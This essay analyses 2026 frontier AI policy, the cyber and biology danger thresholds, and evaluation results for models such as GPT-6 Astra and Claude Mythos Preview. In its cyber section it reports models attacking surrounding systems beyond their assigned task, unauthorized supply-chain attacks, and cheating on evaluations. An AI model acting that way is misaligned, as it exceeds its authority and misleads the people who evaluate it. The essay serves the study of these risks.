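Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defend California's approach as a first step. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and gives government bodies power to check their claims. Lawmakers may lock in a bad rule if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait, and a law that produces evidence helps with both problems. But checking whether a company followed its own rules doesn't show whether those rules were strict enough. Few people could judge that independently. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

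The usual argument against putting the levels in law is that lawmaking is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A statute that describes dangerous hacking skills in detail could be out of date within a year. A tolerable level of risk should change much more slowly, because it depends on what people value and not on what the latest model can do. Legislators could set that level and the harm floor, and leave a regulator to revise the capability descriptions.

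### The June 2026 intervention

Even without such a law, the US government has already stopped a company from offering models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

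The intervention showed that a government can act within days when it wants to, but it showed much less about how much risk the government will accept. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the new process remained confidential, and in early November The Information reported that the administration still refused to release information about the testing framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers, but publishing a risk threshold such as "no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year" would not. Without a published standard, a company can't plan for the limit, and the public can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

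### The November 2026 proposals

At the end of November, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed rules that would bind the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed.

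Embedded evaluators would address a weakness in the present system, in which executives choose the people who judge their models. Someone with an employee's access can see whether a company is interpreting "meaningful" or "reasonably hardened" generously just before a launch. But auditors and evaluators still need a standard to apply. Amodei writes that the risks can't be zero but that the right choices can make them "very small", and a risk threshold would replace that phrase with a number.

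*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the plan has met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the essay appeared, and a rich company can meet heavy requirements more easily than a new one. These are good reasons for someone other than Anthropic to write the details, but they don't show that outside testing is a bad idea, since companies have even more control over the rules without it.

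OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common measurements and incident reporting.

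Shared thresholds would remove one excuse for weak ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its safeguards in some circumstances if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections. If the same rule bound OpenAI and its rivals, none of them could gain much by being less careful. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI makes the similar argument that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules.

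Constantin also notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That goes a little far, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could be strict if somebody independent judged the demonstration, but so far the proposal is mostly an outline.

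OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A company can track perplexity during training, before testing for particular dangers, so a limit on it could give the early warning that critics of the Critical threshold wanted. It could also cover some dangers that nobody has listed. But perplexity measures risk even less directly than a capability threshold does. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack, and the score doesn't measure how many people would misuse them or how good the safeguards are.

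OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That makes sense for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, but it is a poor test for misuse. A company could monitor a model well and still sell it to someone who used it to make a weapon.

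## Cyber: how much time separates High from Critical

A company needs time to prepare between one danger level and the next. When Zvi Mowshowitz complained that High and Critical were too close together, he was partly predicting that models would move quickly from one to the other. Cybersecurity is the domain where this prediction has been tested, because OpenAI has announced models at both levels there.

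| Date | OpenAI's announcement | Time from the first High model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 December 2025 | It will plan as though each new model might be High | 8 weeks before |
| 5 February 2026 | It treats a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time | None |
| 7 August 2026 | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | 6 months after |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra is Critical | Almost 7 months after |

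The February date comes from Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. On 7 August, OpenAI confirmed that it had still rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as High.

Six months is probably the fairest measure of the gap, because OpenAI used roughly the same standard of proof for both announcements. In February it lacked definitive evidence that its model was High, and in early August it lacked definitive evidence that Astra was Critical. But these are the dates when OpenAI reached its conclusions, and the models may have had the abilities earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that scores were still rising at the largest computing budget it allowed. With a larger budget, testers might therefore have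 found sooner that a model met either threshold. If each date is off by up to two months, the real gap was between two and ten months.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At 4.7 months per doubling, tasks would become about 2.4 times as long in the six months between High and Critical. The real growth was probably larger, since AISI found that later models exceeded the trend.

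So Mowshowitz was right about the time, but that doesn't mean OpenAI worded the levels badly. Models that improve this fast will pass any two levels within months unless the levels are very far apart. To get another year of warning at the same rate, OpenAI would have had to set High at tasks about one-sixth as long, roughly what models could manage in February 2025. But no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. Full safeguards on models that weak would have blocked a lot of legitimate work and probably prevented little harm. A lighter level that only required OpenAI to start preparing would have been much less disruptive.

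### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company retired the tests it had used for High because they had become saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be very informative. A test that tops out near High can't measure how far a model is from Critical, so OpenAI needed harder tests to judge Astra.

One replacement was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and has to write a working attack that exploits it. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI warned that this may overstate Astra's skill, since the old flaws could have been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, but recalled a different public one and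 exploited that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and exploited the two unknown flaws that OpenAI later reported to the software's maintainers. These results largely answer the worry that Astra was remembering flaws from its training data, but both sets test only V8. ExploitGym, a broader benchmark, has 869 challenges drawn from V8, the Linux operating system and many other programs, and it gives no credit for partial progress. Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

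These benchmarks mostly start from known flaws, whereas the Critical definition is about unknown ones. To test whether Astra could find such flaws, OpenAI's own experts gave it a goal, the source code of a widely used program, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

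Astra broke into a hardened browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

OpenAI also brought in Irregular, a security company. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving current software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a phone. But neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite, and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

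This appears to conflict with OpenAI's own result. The difference may be due to resources, since OpenAI gave Astra dozens of helpers and more than a day on a single target. OpenAI and Irregular may also use "hardened" differently. Irregular's browser test, for example, had an important protective layer switched off, and Irregular did not count success there as a complete break-in.

The Elite result is weak evidence that Astra has a ceiling. There were only seven Elite challenges, and a model with a one in five chance of solving each would fail all seven about 21 per cent of the time. Irregular's difficulty labels are also predictions, and Astra did better on challenges labeled Hard (39 per cent) than Medium (30 per cent).

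### Whether Astra fits the definition

A model can reach Critical by writing zero-day exploits or by planning new attacks. OpenAI did not say which route Astra took, but its plain-language summary follows the wording of the first.

The exploits were functional and previously unknown, as that wording requires. The "without human intervention" condition also seems mostly satisfied, except in the browser test, where people noticed that Astra had exploited a weaker copy of the browser and sent it back to work on the real one. They didn't help it do the work, but an attacker who missed the difference might have ended up with an exploit that failed on most people's computers.

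The flaws Astra found vary in severity, although "all severity levels" sounds like a demanding standard. According to OpenAI, one flaw it found during Irregular's tests would let a stranger read and change any data in a popular cloud database. Another let a phone app that was only supposed to read text messages change or delete them.

"Many" and "hardened" leave the most to judgment, and the threshold requires both at once. OpenAI describes success against two hardened targets. Irregular's findings cover several more kinds of software, but Irregular says none was fully hardened. Astra also succeeded against 10 of 22 targets in an internal test of software like that in OpenAI's own systems, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days, but OpenAI said that its security doesn't depend on these programs, so they probably don't count as hardened either.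 A strict evaluator would count only two hardened targets, while a generous one could count a dozen or more.

OpenAI also doesn't say how many hardened targets it tried. Breaking two out of two would suggest that Astra could break many others, while two out of thirty would suggest that it was lucky or that those two were unusually weak.

Browsers and operating systems are "critical systems" in the sense that nearly everything else depends on them. But the catastrophe that OpenAI described in 2025 was an attack on military or industrial systems, and none of the reported tests involved a power station or a weapons network. OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards around an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial equipment, and an intrusion into financial systems "with multibillion-dollar consequences". The damage from such an intrusion could fall well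 short of the hundreds of billions of dollars that define severe harm in the framework.

The evidence for the second route was weaker in September. On Irregular's simulations of long, multi-stage attacks, Astra succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. These results suggest that it can carry out an attack from beginning to end, but they give less evidence about whether the strategies were new or the targets hardened, both of which the definition requires.

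A strict committee could have left Astra at High in September without misreading the framework. OpenAI's choice to rate it Critical seems better, because a model that breaks into an up-to-date browser and an operating system within two days can probably do the same to other software, and nobody had time to test hundreds of programs. The choice also matters less than it might seem for the argument that High and Critical are close in time, because even if the committee had waited for AISI's results in December, the gap would have been nearly ten months.

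### What High was supposed to mean

The gap also depends on where High begins, and OpenAI's descriptions of High don't match. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that a High model could either "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or give real help with complicated, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites.

The first half of that reads much like Critical. "Well-defended" and "hardened" mean nearly the same thing, so the main difference is that a Critical model does this to many systems and without human help. The description of High is even stricter in one respect, because it specifies remote exploits, which work from another machine, and Astra's attack on the operating system was not remote. A model that met this half of the description would already be close to Critical, which is the objection Mowshowitz made to the 2023 wording.

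The second half of the paraphrase is far easier to meet, because it only requires assistance. Neither half closely follows the framework's wording about removing bottlenecks. A model that automated thousands of simple attacks would be High under the framework but might meet neither half.

Outsiders can't tell which description OpenAI had in mind when it first treated a model as High in February. If it was the zero-day description, the gap was short partly because OpenAI had placed High just below Critical. If assistance was enough, some earlier models may have qualified. For example, GPT-5.2 helped the careless hacker whom Uren described, although he wasn't stealthy.

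### AISI's network tests

AISI builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can take them over. In 2026 it reported these results:

| Reported | Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | At least 1 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
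| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs |

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and The Decoder notes that no model had passed it before May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported both May results.

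Zero Energy is a much better test against a "hardened" target than the earlier ranges, which contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no such path. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design.

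Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 of computing. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November and also rated Critical, typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

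Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

OpenAI rates what a model can do without safeguards, so the missing safeguards don't affect the rating, though they matter a great deal for judging what a criminal could do with the public version. The setup error makes the absolute result less impressive. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error doesn't explain why it failed where both versions of Astra succeeded.

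The most serious limitation is the lack of defenders. A monitored network would most directly test evasion, a skill that barely improved. In Irregular's evasion tests, Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent. A security team that noticed the intrusion in the first few hours might have ended most of these runs. Still, many organizations have nobody monitoring their networks overnight, and an attacker who pays $168 per attempt can afford to try many of them.

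AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results also supply much of the missing evidence for the second route to Critical, because Astra found its own way through a hardened network.

The High model failed every time and the Critical models succeeded every time, but this doesn't show that the Critical threshold falls at a natural break, because a test that counts only complete takeovers exaggerates differences between models. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The two models were not that far apart, but only Mythos Preview ever finished. GPT-5.6 Sol may likewise have come fairly close to succeeding on Zero Energy.

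Testers also have to check how a model succeeded, because a model that cheats can get credit for a skill it doesn't have. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a similar decision four months before OpenAI. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it offered the model only to a limited group of defensive partners under Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). According to Epoch AI, a research group, Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it put more than $100 million into the effort to secure "the world's most critical software".

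No formal threshold seems to have required this. Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold even in July, so the company apparently acted on a general judgment that attackers should not get the model at the same time as defenders. Mowshowitz had recommended something similar for his hypothetical model just below High.

Later that month, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On AISI's hardest set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, Digital Today reported. AISI saw the results as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and launched it, with extra access for vetted defenders.

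Anthropic and OpenAI therefore made very different decisions about models of similar measured ability. If Anthropic was right, a model at only the High level was already too dangerous for an ordinary launch in April, and OpenAI's strictest rules started too late. But if the safeguards for High were enough, as OpenAI judged, Anthropic kept a useful tool from many legitimate defenders for little benefit.

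Skeptics of Anthropic's warnings have pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. That only weakly supports OpenAI's decision, because even a launch with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster would usually go well. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, and Anthropic's partners may have fixed some of the flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. The benchmarks may also have missed a real difference between the models. In AISI's May test, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5.

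### Attacks with weaker models

If attackers were already doing serious damage with models below High or Critical, that would be more direct evidence than any benchmark result that the thresholds are too high. So far, attackers have used AI in a growing number of ordinary attacks, but none is known to have caused a catastrophe.

In November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had hit organizations in several sectors with software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. Security teams originally used such software to test their own defenses. Attackers reportedly used one such tool against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

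The NCSC said the rise was largely because these tools were easy to get and attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of them. The tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but they were also noisy, so defenders could detect them fairly easily.

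Official statements from earlier in the autumn differ. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) again reported no matching rise in exploitation, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. These accounts can all be true if attackers have switched to AI faster than they have increased the total number of attacks. Alternatively, the NCSC may have gathered more reports by late November.

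The attacks that the NCSC describes are the kind the framework's definition of High covers, because AI has made existing methods easier to use on a large scale. But they didn't require models that could write zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. If OpenAI applied the stricter half of its December description, its threshold was too high to catch this kind of harm. If it applied the framework's wording, the threshold was probably about right, though Uren's hacker had succeeded with a model that OpenAI did not treat as High.

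A lower threshold at OpenAI would have prevented only some of these attacks. OpenAI has no control over attackers who run open models. It has more influence over the resellers, at least those selling access to its own models, because it could find and close their accounts with better monitoring.

Models have also caused harm without a malicious user. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests. In most of that summer's cases, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, which takes far less than Critical ability.

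The cyber thresholds are based on what a model can do, but in these incidents its tendency to exceed its instructions mattered at least as much. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built simulations of it in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But in different simulations later that month, AISI found that Astra made unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain, meaning software that other people's programs rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Evidently, one simulation doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave in another.

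None of this harm comes near thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so the record gives no direct evidence that a model below Critical can cause harm on that scale. It does show that a lot of smaller harm can happen before models reach Critical, and the NCSC expects more. After AISI's December results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

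### Evidence that would settle it

OpenAI could run every model it released between February and September 2026 through the tests it used for Astra, with the same tools and computing budget. If the scores rose steadily, the company could have forecast the Critical rating months ahead, and six months may have been enough warning. If they stayed low until Astra and then jumped, an earlier High rating would have helped little, and OpenAI would have needed a rule that took effect before it trained Astra.

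"Many" is easier to define. Before the next evaluation, an outside body could choose 20 hardened systems, including some industrial ones, and OpenAI could state how many a model must break to be rated Critical. OpenAI would then publish the model's failures as well as its successes. Another tester might still prefer a different list or number, but everyone would know what the rating meant.

AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks. If Astra's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 10 per cent on those ranges, the case for calling it Critical would be weaker, at least by the second route. If the rate fell only slightly, that would suggest that many real companies are in danger from models like it.

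To measure actual harm, researchers most need to know which models attackers use. Reports of AI-assisted attacks seldom name the model, and usually identify only the attack software, if anything. If investigators and AI companies recorded the model, its rating and the cost of the damage, researchers could see how much harm comes from models below each level. Open models would be the hardest to identify, because attackers can run them privately.

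Open models will also provide a less controlled test of whether Critical is too high. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, an open model with roughly Astra's abilities will be released between January and April 2027, and anyone will be able to download it and remove its safeguards. AISI cautions that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. A catastrophic attack using an open model weaker than Astra would be strong evidence that Critical is too high. A year without a catastrophic attack after open models catch up would be some evidence that it isn't, although defenders would deserve part of the credit if they had used the time to fix their systems.

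## Biology: how much help counts, and whether it can be measured

Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their biological safeguards in 2025, although neither had shown that any model met its thresholds. In OpenAI's framework, a High model gives a novice "meaningful" help with making a known biological threat. Chatbots clearly know a lot of biology. The dispute is over how much their help must improve a novice's chances to count as meaningful, and whether any practical test can detect an improvement of that size.

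### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a set of protections called ASL-3, which included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, as it had been able to do for every earlier model, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed it.

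In June 2025, OpenAI executives warned that they expected coming models to reach High soon. Fortune (2025) reported the company's concern that people with no scientific background might be able to create dangerous biological agents. According to BGR, o3, one of OpenAI's most advanced models at the time, was still below High. On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. It used the same sentence for GPT-5 in August, according to the text preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. Also in August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for help with chemical,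 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The companies had some small studies of people writing plans and high model scores on written tests, but very little evidence from real laboratories. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that earlier public studies of hands-on work were rare and had ten participants or fewer, covered only short tasks, or both.

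### Written plans and exam questions

Researchers first tried to measure uplift by asking people to write plans. In a January 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, small teams played attackers and spent up to 80 hours per person planning a biological attack. Some teams had the internet and a chatbot, and others had only the internet. Experts graded the plans, and the grades showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

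OpenAI published a study of GPT-4 the same month. It randomly assigned 50 biology experts and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then graded their written answers to questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, AI CERTs reports. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 refused requests in about a tenth of the students' chats, which may have limited their gain.

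Anthropic's trial for Opus 4 found a much larger effect. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Under Anthropic's threat models, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and five times or more would increase it significantly. Opus 4 was just under the lower figure, but the groups were small, so the true uplift could easily have been above it, and Anthropic decided that it couldn't rule out the danger.

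The cut-offs concern a person's chance of real-world success, but the trial marked written plans, and a plan with 2.5 times the marks isn't necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work. If a plan has to be nearly complete to work, an increase from 25 to 63 might make no difference, or it might make a huge one by making a few of the best plans complete enough.

Companies also test what models know without involving any novices. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a set of 322 questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments. A model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement in a list and no false ones. The 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. Two months after the test came out, OpenAI still rated o3 below High, so it evidently did not think that beating virologists at answering questions was enough.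 That is reasonable, but it leaves open what such a score is evidence of.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI took up that problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025). According to Hong and colleagues' summary, they argue that benchmarks don't capture the hands-on skill needed to turn written instructions into a working experiment. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. If Ho and Berg are right, the tests are more useful for clearing weak models than for identifying dangerous ones, because a model that fails them probably can't help a novice much, but one that passes may not be able to either.

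### The laboratory trial

Hong and Kleinman work at Active Site, a research group that ran the largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory biology. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and included 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with chatbots blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

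Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the kind of work that worries biosecurity experts. Participants were trained in safety and in how to use chatbots, but not in biology. The staff who graded the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

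| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended regularly | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, which was completing the three core tasks. It seemed to help most with cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy and growing. The difference on that task narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants. It met the standard among participants who attended regularly, but this was one of several comparisons, and one of them could have looked significant by chance. The AI group also completed the cell culture task about six days sooner.

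Hong and colleagues then looked at partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and at 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI got that far. From all five tasks combined, they estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much more of the data.

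The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but the actual figures were around 6 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling.

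Participants had access to Opus 4 from the first day, so the trial is a fairly direct check on Anthropic's decision a month earlier. Even the top of the estimated range, 2.62, is slightly below the uplift of 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably gave less help than Anthropic feared. That doesn't make the decision a mistake, because a company that waits for proof will sometimes release a dangerous model. But it suggests that the "cannot rule out" standard led Anthropic to add safeguards before models gave beginners much practical help in biology.

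One objection is that making a weapon takes many tasks, and small advantages could multiply. Independent 1.42-fold advantages on three tasks would give a combined advantage of about 2.9-fold. The trial found little sign of this, as the estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32-fold. But the range for that estimate extended up to 2.35, and a real project would involve more than three tasks.

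### Why the studies disagree

Opus 4 appeared to give an uplift of 2.5 in Anthropic's trial, while a group of models that included it gave about 1.4 in Active Site's. The most likely reason is that participants in Anthropic's trial wrote plans and could submit whatever the model produced, while those in Active Site's had to do the laboratory work themselves. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like. The models gave good instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes on a task that required analyzing genetic sequences. On that task, the AI group requested its materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones.

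A beginner may not notice such mistakes. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, and an expert who gets a bad answer can recognize it and ask again. Beginners often don't know what to ask. OpenAI's 2024 study fits this explanation, since the experts gained more than the students, although both gains were small enough to be due to chance.

Active Site's participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to complete the cell culture task. By the end, the AI group considered its chatbots less helpful than it had in the second week, while the internet group had become more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

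The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. But an attacker could spend years instead of eight weeks, study at home and work with other people. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial's age is the biggest problem with applying it to current models. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, up from o3's 43.8. SecureBio excludes questions the model refused, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable. Models can also now carry out long tasks as agents, which might make them better at guiding someone through weeks of work. But Active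 Site's participants could already use o3, which scored twice as well as the virologists, and they had little success in the laboratory. Nobody can assume that a further 17 points would lead to much more.

### What a fixed baseline does to the measurement

In Active Site's trial, the internet group had search engines and videos but no chatbots, which closely matches OpenAI's 2021 baseline. The trial therefore measured very nearly what the definition of High describes.

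A moving baseline would have been much harder to test against. Suppose last year's model made a beginner 1.3 times as likely to succeed as they would be with the internet alone, and this year's makes them 1.4 times as likely. Compared with last year's model, the new one raises the beginner's chance of success by only about 8 per cent, which would take a very large trial to detect.

But the fixed baseline is becoming harder to reproduce. Most students have learned to study with chatbots, and much of the web contains chatbot-written text. Even in 2025, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted they had sometimes used AI to study for the trial. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions, but a researcher who repeats the trial in 2028 may struggle to find anyone who still works as people did in 2021.

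### The evidence behind the latest ratings

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) still described the model's High rating in biology as precautionary, and said that laboratory studies might eventually change it. OpenAI rested the rating partly on specialists' attempts to misuse the model, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies, and partly on these four written tests:

| Test | OpenAI's cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
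| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

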